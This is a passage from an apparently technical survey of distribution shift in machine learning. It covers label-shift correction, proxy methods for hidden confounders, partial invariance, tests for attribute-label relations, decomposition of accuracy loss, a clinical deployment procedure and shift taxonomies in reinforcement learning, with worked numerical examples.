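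A second experiment used measurements of gene activity in single cells, with one gene as the label and nine others as features. The genes have many unrecorded common causes, and no subset of features passed the invariance test. Kostin and colleagues therefore had to use all 512 subsets as candidates, so the procedure ran without any causal knowledge.

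## Shifts under which no single predictor stays optimal

In the gene-activity data that Kostin and colleagues used, no subset of features kept a stable relation to the label. Invariant methods need such a relation. If patients with certain readings have a 25% chance of disease at one hospital and 75% at another, the best guess at the first hospital is the worst at the second. The engineer therefore needs some information about the new domain, and the amount needed depends on why P(Y | X) changed.

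### Changed label rates

In an anti-causal problem, the label rate can change while each class still produces the same inputs. An engineer can then estimate the new rate without any new labels. Suppose a classifier flags 75% of people with a disease and 25% of people without it. These two rates depend only on what the inputs look like within each class, so they carry over to the new domain. If a share q of people there have the disease, the classifier flags a share

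0.75q + 0.25(1 − q)

If it flags 35% of the target cases, q = (0.35 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 20%. Using 35% as the rate would overstate it by 15 percentage points.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this calculation to any number of classes. Their method starts with the classifier's confusion matrix C, whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the share of held-out training-domain examples with prediction i and label j. Write μ for the shares of each prediction in the target data and w for the ratios of new to old label frequencies. Then

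μ = C w, so w = C⁻¹ μ

If the two labels were equally common in training, the weights in the example are w = 0.4 for people with the disease and 1.6 for the others. The engineer can retrain the model with these weights. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that one can instead use them to update the model's predicted probabilities. The update multiplies each class's probability by its weight and rescales the results to sum to 1. A prediction of 75% becomes 43%, as in the earlier example with digit shapes.

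The method needs labelled data from the old domain and unlabelled inputs from the new one. Every class in the new domain must also occur in training, and C must be invertible. With two classes, C is invertible if the classifier flags sick and healthy people at different rates. The classifier can otherwise be inaccurate or badly calibrated.

A weak classifier makes the estimate less precise. In the example, dividing by 0.75 − 0.25 doubles any error in the share of patients flagged. With 100 target patients, that share has a standard error of about 5 points, so the estimated disease rate has a standard error of about 10 points. A classifier that flagged 55% of sick people and 45% of healthy ones would multiply any error in the share by ten instead of two.

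Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, built prediction sets from the estimated weights without accounting for this uncertainty. A prediction set is a list of labels meant to include the true one 90% of the time, but with 100 examples from each domain, these sets fell well short of 90%. To fix this, they put a confidence interval around every entry of C and μ, then use linear programming to find the smallest and largest value of each weight that fits all the intervals. By the same reasoning, if each of the three rates in the example could be off by 5 percentage points in either direction, the disease rate could be anywhere from 0 to 40%.

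Another approach chooses the label rates that make the target inputs most likely, using the classifier's predicted probabilities. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes both approaches and a variant of the matrix method that pulls the weights towards 1. The likelihood approach uses more of the information in each prediction, but Li and colleagues point out that it needs a well-calibrated classifier.

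All these estimates fail if the distribution of inputs within a class also changes. Suppose a new scanner makes the classifier flag 35% of healthy people instead of 25%. If nobody in a population were ill, the classifier would flag 35% of them, and the formula would give a disease rate of 20%.

### Label rates and features that shift together

Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, address this combination without using any target data. They bound the loss in a new domain by

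old loss + Σ_c |π_new(c) − π_old(c)| · loss_c + L Σ_c π_new(c) · W(c)

Here π(c) is the frequency of class c, and loss_c is the model's loss on that class in the old domains. W(c) is the Wasserstein distance between the class's features in the old and new domains, and L limits how fast the loss can change as the features move.

The bound separates the two shifts but can be loose. A classifier that is wrong 25% of the time in both classes has 25% error at any label rate. If the rate falls from 50% to 20%, the middle term still adds 0.3 × 0.25 once for each class, which raises the bound to 40%.

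Their training method, RC-ALIGN, sets aside one training domain at a time. It trains on the others with the usual classification loss and an alignment loss, which pulls each example's features towards the average features of the same class in other domains. It then checks the updated model on the domain it set aside.

The theoretical link between this alignment loss and the bound is weak. Yeom and colleagues prove that the average of W(c) is at most the alignment loss, plus a measure of scatter, plus the diameter of the feature space. But the distance between two distributions cannot exceed that diameter, so the inequality holds however badly the features are aligned. The case for the method therefore has to come from experiments, in which Yeom and colleagues report that it beat the leading methods on standard benchmarks and on datasets where some classes are rare and class frequencies differ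 between domains.

RC-ALIGN cannot estimate the label rate in an unseen domain. But if alignment succeeds, the features within each class have the same distribution across domains, as the confusion-matrix method requires. An engineer who later obtains unlabelled target inputs could therefore also apply that method's correction.

### A change in a hidden common cause

Let U be an unrecorded variable that affects both X and Y. If the distribution of U changes, P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can all change at once, although P(X, Y | U) stays the same. In the confounded-outcome structure, U could affect the label but not the invariant features. Here U affects the features too, so there may be no useful representation that satisfies any of the three independence constraints.

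A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about U. Suppose doctors want to predict a lung disease in patients with a particular cough. Among these patients, the disease affects 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, but the records don't show who smokes. They do include a questionnaire, in which 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers say they smoke.

| Hospital | Smokers (unrecorded) | Say they smoke | Have the disease |
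|---|---|---|---|
| First training hospital | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Second training hospital | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| New hospital | 75% | 70% | Unknown |

Both recorded columns depend linearly on the hidden share of smokers, so they also depend linearly on each other. The two training hospitals determine the line:

disease rate = 0.125 + 0.75 × share who say they smoke

At the new hospital this gives 65%, which is correct, since 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%. The calculation uses neither the number of smokers nor the accuracy of the questionnaire.

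It assumes that smokers and non-smokers answer the questionnaire in the same way at every hospital, and that their answers give no further information about the disease once smoking is known. It also assumes that the share of smokers differs between the training hospitals. A hidden variable with more values would need more training domains and a more detailed proxy. The new hospital has to supply symptoms and questionnaires but does not need to supply diagnoses.

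Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2023) and Tsai and colleagues (2024) developed proxy methods for domain adaptation. *When Shift Happens* traces the approach to earlier work on estimating causal effects, where proxies stand in for unmeasured common causes.

Simply adding the questionnaire answer to the model's inputs helps less. For a patient who reports smoking, the risk is 65% at the first hospital and 78% at the new one. This difference is smaller than without the answer, when the risk goes from 35% to 65%, but P(Y | X) still shifts.

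Sometimes the inputs themselves can act as the proxy. Suppose U is constant within each domain, and

X = U + noise
Y = X − 3U

Within a domain, Y rises by 1 for each unit of X. But if U is 0 in one training domain and 2 in the other, and the noise has variance 1, a regression on the pooled data gives a slope of −1/2. *When Shift Happens* reports a similar simulation, in which ordinary regression learned a slope with the wrong sign and IRM, VREx and GroupDRO behaved much the same. Adding summary statistics of X for each domain, such as its mean, recovered the right sign. In the equations above, the mean of X equals U, so a model that receives it can learn Y = X − 3 · mean(X). Using this model in a new domain requires a batch of inputs from that domain to compute the mean.

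Reddy and colleagues conclude that models should learn relations specific to each value of the hidden variable U instead of a single invariant one. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2025) does this without any inputs from the test domain, using a model with a separate expert for each value of U. According to *When Shift Happens*, this method requires discrete proxies, and every value of U in the test domain must have occurred in training.

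The evidence from real data is less clear than that from the simulation. When Reddy and colleagues compared methods using all features, IRM and VREx were less accurate than XGBoost in new domains. The table also gives each method's accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, in percent, averaged over eight tabular datasets.

| Method | Training domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2 | 77.0 |
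| Neural network | 83.6 | 73.3 |
| GroupDRO | 78.4 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 71.2 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 59.7 | 63.1 |

IRM and VREx were already far behind in the training domains, where there was no shift. Each figure averages five random hyperparameter settings, which disadvantages methods that need careful tuning. GroupDRO lost fewer points in new domains than the neural network did. The table supports using ERM on such data, but it doesn't show that hidden common causes are the reason.

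Reddy and colleagues also measured shifts in these datasets using mutual information, and took the presence of all four types as a sign of hidden common causes. Some of the measurements can't be right. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(X; E) + I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y)

For the income dataset, the published values are 0.147 + 2.059 on the left and 0.075 + 0.168 on the right. The two sides should be equal, so the shift in P(Y | X) should be about 0.1, not 2.059. Even correct measurements could not identify the cause, because several different changes could produce the same four shifts.

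### A change in the label's own mechanism

The process that produces the label can change. For example, a new strain of a virus may infect more young people, so that the relation between age and infection differs from the one in the training data. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) shows that a model can still adapt without new labels if the mechanism that produces at least one effect of the label has not changed.

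Suppose that among people of a given age, a blood marker averages 8 in those with the infection and 2 in those without it. If the marker averages 3.5 at this age in the training data, 25% of these people are infected, because 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5. If it averages 5 in the new domain, 50% are. In general, with m(x) for the marker's average at age x in the new domain, and g₁(x) and g₀(x) for its averages with and without the infection,

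P_new(Y = 1 | x) = (m(x) − g₀(x)) / (g₁(x) − g₀(x))

This repeats the confusion-matrix calculation separately at each x, with the marker in place of the classifier's prediction. Labelled training data supply g₁ and g₀, and unlabelled data from the new domain supply m. Goddard and Xiang call the property partial invariance because part of the formula is the same in every domain while m can change.

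The marker's mechanism must be exactly the same in every domain. A new strain that also raised the marker in infected people would bias the result. The variables in x must include all the marker's other causes and no effects of the label. With L classes, the method needs L − 1 unchanged effects, or one effect and an assumption about the form of P(Y | x), such as a logistic model. The method still works if age and infection have a hidden common cause, as long as that cause doesn't affect the marker.

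The final prediction uses a person's age, but it uses marker levels only through their average. This seems to discard useful information, since the marker's relation to the label is stable. An engineer who knew the marker's full distribution in each class could use Bayes' rule to include the person's own reading.

In practice, it may be unclear which variables are unchanged effects, so the algorithm tries many combinations and gives each a score with two parts. The first is the expected error on the new inputs, calculated from the model's own predicted probabilities. The second is a penalty for differences between training domains in the average residual of the supposed effect. A mechanism that is stable in training but changes in the new domain would not increase this penalty.

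Goddard and Xiang simulated two-class problems in which the coefficients that determine the label were between 1 and 2 in training and between −4 and 0 in the test. Their method averaged about 95% accuracy, compared with about 45% for a standard neural network and about 50% for stabilised regression, an invariance method. They designed the simulation to satisfy their method's assumptions. Their method also received inputs from the test domain, which the other methods did not, so part of the gap reflects extra data.

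They then used data from the light tunnel in the Causal Chamber project to classify the brightness of a green light into three levels from sensor readings and other variables. Each domain had a different range of brightness. The neural version of their method was the most accurate whichever domain they held out. But the experimenters set the brightness at random, so it has no causes whose influence could change. A new range of brightness is close to ordinary label shift, and the comparison didn't include a method that corrects for label shift.

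Changes in how people define or record a label are harder to handle. Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and that hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. The typical symptoms of patients labelled "pneumonia" therefore changed when the coding rule did. No effect of the disease keeps a fixed relation to such a label, so the engineer needs new labels or a way to translate the old ones.

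### How common shifts in P(Y | X) are

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the accuracy lost in new domains came from changes in P(Y | X). They used five tabular datasets. Three came from the US census and covered income, moving house and public health insurance, while the other two covered traffic accidents and taxi journeys. The domains were mostly states or cities, and also years for health insurance. They trained 22 algorithms in more than 86,000 configurations.

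To separate changes in P(X) from changes in P(Y | X), they compared the domains on inputs that are common in both. If p and q are the input densities in the old and new domains, the density of the shared distribution is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). If a model does worse on these shared inputs with the new domain's labels than with the old one's, the cause is a change in P(Y | X). The rest of the drop in performance comes from the change in P(X).

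The table shows results for the best XGBoost model in seven selected cases. The last column gives the R² of a linear fit between accuracy in the old domain and accuracy in the new one, across all algorithms and settings.

| Task | Change of domain | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to P(Y given X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
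| Taxi journeys | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger → older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last case by changing the mix of ages within California. Accuracy in the old domain predicted accuracy in the new one well only in the two cases where a shift in P(X) was the main source of the loss. In the other cases, choosing the model with the highest accuracy in the old domain was much less reliable.

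They also report totals for 169 pairs of domains, but these are hard to interpret. They attribute the loss mainly to changes in P(Y | X) in 80% of pairs in one passage and 87.2% in another. In both passages, they describe the 169 as pairs that lost more than 8 points. But 169 is also the number of all possible pairs in the six natural settings, including the health insurance pair, which lost only 6.4 points. If they did leave out pairs with small losses, the percentages apply only to harmful shifts.

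Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables explain much of the change in P(Y | X). They found that the relation between the features and income differed most between California and Puerto Rico among university-educated people in fields such as business, law and education. They guessed that language mattered in these jobs and added a census variable for proficiency in English. XGBoost's accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.8% to 79.7%, while its accuracy in California hardly changed. The same variable brought no significant improvement in South Dakota. Collecting 250 labelled examples from the group where the relation differed most helped more than collecting 250 at random from Puerto Rico.

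The datasets cover only economics and traffic, so the percentages may not apply to other fields. Liu and colleagues expect strong shifts in P(Y | X) to be rarer in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label. Medical records are probably more like the census tables, since they often lack information on income and habits.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expands the study, and its 2025 revision covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of domains and 45 methods. Shifts in P(Y | X) were again the most common, and robust methods did no better than standard ones. The accuracy of distributionally robust optimisation depended more on model type and hyperparameters than on the set of distributions the method was meant to guard against. The expanded version shares authors and some data with the original study, so it is not an independent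 replication.

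## Finding out which kind of shift a dataset has

An engineer can correct for a new label rate only if the distribution of inputs within each class has not changed, and an independence constraint helps most when it fits the causal graph. So the engineer needs to know which shift has occurred, or is likely to occur, before choosing a method. Data can supply part of this knowledge, and how much depends mainly on what the dataset records and whether it includes labels from the new domain.

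### Tests for the relation between attribute and label

Kaur and colleagues choose constraints according to whether an attribute is independent, causal, confounded or selected. They also give a series of tests that can sometimes determine the relation from labelled data covering several domains:

1. If A ⊥ Y, the attribute is independent.
2. If not, but Y ⊥ E | A, it is selected.
3. If neither holds, but X ⊥ E | A, Y, it is causal.
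4. Otherwise it is confounded.

The tests follow from d-separation when the domain affects the attribute. For a selected attribute, the path from domain to label is E → A → S ← Y, and conditioning on A blocks it. For a causal attribute, the path is E → A ← Y, so conditioning on A opens it and the second test fails. The third test also conditions on the label, which blocks every path from the domain to the image. For a confounded attribute, the path E → A ← C → Y ← X_c → X has colliders at A and Y, and the third test opens it by conditioning on both.

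In the coloured digits dataset, 90% of images with the colour usually given to label 1 have label 1 in one training domain and 80% do in the other, so the attribute is not selected. In both domains, 75% of images with that colour and label 1 have shape 1. The tests therefore correctly return "causal".

The third test also fails for a confounded attribute. In the earlier example, Y is 1 if either of two fair coins, X_c and C, is 1. Let A agree with C 90% of the time in one domain and 60% in another. Among examples with A = 1 and Y = 1, X_c is then 1 in about 53% of cases in the first domain and 62.5% in the second.

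Kaur and colleagues state these tests for a special case in which the dataset records every attribute and the causal features have the same distribution in every domain. All the attributes associated with the label must also have the same relation to it.

The second test also requires the selection rule to be the same in every domain. If one hospital selects patients more strictly than another, the label can depend on the domain even among examples with the same attribute, and the tests then return "causal". Kaur and colleagues' artificial data for selected attributes use a rule that differs between domains, so the second test would fail on them. This mistake would not affect their algorithm, which uses the same constraint for causal and selected attributes.

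With too few examples, a test may miss a real dependence, and the procedure would then stop early and return "independent" or "selected". The third test is especially demanding for images because it compares whole images within each combination of label and attribute.

The tests cannot identify the relation when the causal features vary between domains. The domain is then associated with the label through X_c → Y and with the image through X_c → X, and neither test can block these paths because X_c is unobserved. Both tests therefore fail whatever the relation is, and the procedure always returns "confounded" for an attribute associated with the label. For the lighting shift in small NORB, whose domains contain different toys, the procedure would have selected φ ⊥ A | E, which scored nine points below the right constraint.

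Looking within a single domain does not solve this, because the dataset contains X rather than X_c, and X depends on A under all four relations. With X_c, an engineer could check whether it is independent of A, or only independent given the label.

The user therefore has to specify how the attribute relates to the label when using CACM, and this is not always obvious. In one medical dataset, patients who were lying down were more likely to be ill, and Kaur and colleagues call position a confounded attribute. But if illness made the patients lie down, the label causes the attribute and the opposite constraint applies.

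### Learning the structure along with the model

The SaCRL method from *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* tries to avoid choosing a graph by weighting Wang and Veitch's three constraints during training. It assumes instead that one of their three structures is correct and that the domain acts through hidden common causes. The training domains must also differ enough in P(X), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) for the method to tell the structures apart.

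SaCRL measures violations with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if two variables are independent. For a conditional constraint, SaCRL first uses regression to remove whatever the conditioning variable can predict, then applies HSIC to the residuals. This is a valid test if the noise is additive. If Vₖ is the violation of constraint k, the weight of that constraint is

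exp(−βVₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−βVⱼ)

Violations of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 give nearly equal weights at β = 1, but weights of 81%, 18% and 1% at β = 50. SaCRL starts with a small β and raises it during training, because early estimates of the violations are noisy. On artificial data with 2,000 examples, SaCRL identified the confounded-descendant structure in 89% of runs, compared with 79.5% for a version that always followed the lowest violation.

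The paper also includes five tests built from three published causal networks, so the true structure did not depend on the method. SaCRL chose correctly in 75% to 95% of runs. None of the five tests was anti-causal, although Wang and Veitch think many benchmark tasks are.

SaCRL reports the gap between its two largest weights as a measure of confidence. It also tests whether the best constraint fits the data, which matters because SaCRL can choose the same wrong structure in every run. In one simulation, X and Y influenced each other, which none of the three structures allows. SaCRL chose the confounded descendant in all five runs, even though the paper reports average weights of about 0.42 for both that structure and the anti-causal one. Even with the wrong structure, its accuracy was still 12.7 points above ERM's.

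Identification also depended on the number of training domains. It was reliable with three or more but unstable with two, and the coloured digits provide only two.

Very good features can make the structure harder to identify. A feature that always equals the label satisfies both φ ⊥ E | Y and Y ⊥ E | φ, so we cannot use violations of these constraints to distinguish an anti-causal problem from a confounded descendant. The choice between the two constraints doesn't matter for this feature, but the selected structure is little evidence of how the data arose.

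### Attributing a loss of accuracy

An engineer who already has a model and some data from the new domain can ask how much of the lost accuracy comes from a change in P(X) and how much from a change in P(Y | X). *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduced this decomposition, which Liu and colleagues used to calculate the percentages they report for census data. Below, S is the same shared distribution of inputs.

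Let R_old(x) be the model's expected loss at input x when labels follow the old domain's P(Y | X), and R_new(x) the same for the new domain. The increase in loss is the sum of three terms:

- E_S[R_old] − E_old[R_old], from a change in P(X)
- E_S[R_new − R_old], from a change in P(Y | X)
- E_new[R_new] − E_S[R_new], from a further change in P(X)

Suppose the inputs distinguish only younger and older people:

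| | Share in old domain | Share in new domain | Share in S | Error under old P(Y given X) | Error under new P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Older | 20% | 80% | 50% | 30% | 40% |

The error rises from 14% to 34%. Moving from the old inputs to S raises it to 20%, switching to the new P(Y | X) raises it to 25%, and moving from S to the new inputs adds the remaining 9 points.

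Cai and colleagues suggest a different response to each term. If the first is large, the model does badly on inputs that appear in the training data but are now more common, so reweighting that data may be enough. If the second is large, the engineer may need new labels or additional variables. If the third is large, there is reason to collect examples of the inputs that were rare or absent in training.

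The split is partly a convention. If we change all the inputs first and keep the old P(Y | X), the error rises to 26%, which leaves 8 points for the change in P(Y | X) instead of 5. We can't do this when some new inputs never occurred in the old domain, because R_old is undefined for them. Cai and colleagues found that other reasonable choices of S led to similar qualitative conclusions.

To estimate the terms, they train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. With equal numbers from each domain, they weight each old example by the predicted probability that it is new, and each new example by the predicted probability that it is old. In the old domain above, younger people get a weight of 0.2 and older people 0.8, so the two groups count equally, as they do in S. The estimates depend heavily on the quality of the classifier. If it cannot tell the domains apart at all, every weight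 is the same, and the method attributes the entire loss to P(Y | X).

Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, using shifts whose causes they knew. They trained a model on West Virginia data to predict employment without using education. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia but 61% in Maryland. The decomposition attributed much of the loss to a change in P(Y | X), and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. The decomposition alone would not have identified education as the missing variable.

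In two further tests, they changed the age distribution of the training data. When everyone in training was 25 or younger, most of the loss on the general population was in the third term, and training on data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data over-represented young people but still included older people, the first term was larger, and reweighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

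The method also works with learned features φ(X) in place of X. Cai and colleagues used it to examine why DANN did no better than ERM on satellite images from later years. DANN lost less accuracy than ERM from changes in the distribution of its features, but more from changes in P(Y | φ). Zhao and colleagues' one-dimensional example has the same failure. However, Cai and colleagues' domain classifier was a simple logistic regression, and any difference between the domains that it missed would count as a change in P(Y | φ).

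What an engineer can learn depends on the data available from the new domain:

| Data from the new domain | What the engineer can estimate |
|---|---|
| None | Shifts between the training domains only |
| Inputs without labels | The change in P(X) and the first term; also the new label rate, if P(X given Y) is unchanged |
| Inputs with some labels | All three terms |

Unlabelled inputs cannot reveal a change in P(Y | X) without further assumptions, because two hospitals could have identical inputs and opposite labels. The labelled sample can be useful for diagnosis even if it is too small to train a new model. With 400 labelled examples, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and weighting the examples usually increases this. A sample of that size is enough to detect a 9-point loss in accuracy, but not to estimate precisely how much of the loss comes from each kind of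 shift.

Other methods look for the variables involved in a shift. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) attributes a loss caused by a change in P(Y | X) to a small set of features in tabular data. *Identifying Causal Mechanism Shifts Under Additive Models with Arbitrary Noise* searches for the variables whose causal mechanisms have changed, assuming that noise is additive.

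*CausalShift* (2026), a preprint, automates the choice of a remedy once a shift has been diagnosed. It grades the available causal knowledge from level A, a full graph, to level D, a single high-dimensional dataset. It then divides the loss between changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y | X) and looks up a method, such as reweighting for P(X) or retraining for P(Y | X). On coloured digits, it reports reducing the gap between training-domain and test-domain accuracy by 72.5 points. This is weak evidence for the diagnosis, because a model that guesses at random also has almost no gap.

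### A procedure for healthcare

The decompositions measure the effect of a shift but do not identify its cause. Butler and colleagues propose a four-stage procedure in which clinicians and engineers try to work out the likely causes before they deploy a model, returning to earlier stages as problems emerge. One of their worked examples is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs.

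In the first stage, problem conceptualisation, users decide what the model should predict, from which inputs and in which domains. Here the input X is a photograph of a skin lesion and the label Y is the biopsy result. Clinicians sometimes mark suspicious areas before taking the photograph, and marking habits differ between doctors and institutions. To help users find such sources of variation, Butler and colleagues sort them into changes in the patient population, changes in how hospitals treat, select and measure patients, and changes in medical definitions. Measurement changes, for example, when a model trained on body mass index measured in a clinic later receives figures that patients report themselves.

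The second stage is a causal description. For the melanoma model, it contains these paths:

Y ← disease → appearance → X
appearance → markings → X
E → markings

The model should use the information from the first path. The markings also help predict the label in training because doctors mark lesions that look suspicious, but this relationship depends on local marking habits. The domain may also be associated with the label because hospitals differ in which patients they receive or biopsy.

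The third stage, feasibility analysis, involves checking whether enough information remains without the unstable features, and whether the necessary data, computing power and permissions are available. For skin lesions, datasets from several sites with different markings already exist. A fix is less feasible in another of Butler and colleagues' cases, predicting readmission for heart failure. Admission rules create a misleading association between asthma and heart failure, and the proposed weights correct for it only if the hospital also has data on people it did not admit.

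The last stage is to choose a deployment strategy. An engineer can digitally remove the markings and train on the edited photographs. Comparing a model's predictions on the original and edited photographs also shows whether the model relies on the markings. The alternative is to train on data from several hospitals and suppress features associated with the domain.

The second strategy still requires a constraint, and the graph does not determine which one. Suppose referrals make melanoma more common at some hospitals. If biopsies are accurate, the distribution of lesion appearance within each label is the same across hospitals, which supports φ ⊥ E | Y. Suppose instead that hospitals differ in how suspicious a lesion must look before they biopsy it. The lesions in the data then look different across hospitals even within a label, but P(Y | appearance) stays fixed, which supports Y ⊥ E | φ.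 Removing the markings avoids this choice, though it does not address other differences, such as cameras.

Butler and colleagues describe their procedure as a way of reasoning, not an algorithm that selects a method. They acknowledge that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, and that people may not know how to detect some shifts or even think of them. A model's performance also depends on workflows, policy targets and professional norms, which can be hard to describe mathematically. Their three cases are worked examples without measured results, so they do not show whether teams that follow the procedure choose better methods.

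### What changes when an agent acts

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns from rewards for its actions. Those actions also affect which data the agent sees, so a change in the data is even harder to trace to its source. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates what changes, when it changes and what an observer sees as a result.

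Five components can change: the starting state, how the agent observes the current state, how the system carries out the agent's policy, how actions alter the state, and how the system assigns rewards. These can change between training and deployment, during continuing interaction, or both. The observed effects include lower rewards and different sequences of states and actions.

These effects do not show which component changed. An agent trained on a fixed dataset may reach states that the dataset hardly covers because it has learned a new policy, even if nothing else has changed. Wibowo and colleagues found no method that performed best under every change, either in the benchmarks they reviewed or in their own experiments with three algorithms in a simple grid world. They recommend that claims of robustness state which component changed and when.

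They knew the source in their experiments because they had changed it themselves, and they leave identifying an unknown source to future research. *Planning Under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) addresses a version of this problem for planning when the agent cannot observe the full state. The framework represents each possible shift as an intervention on a causal model and updates the agent's beliefs about the current state and the domain. The agent can therefore act to find out which component has changed, which a classifier trained on a fixed dataset cannot do.
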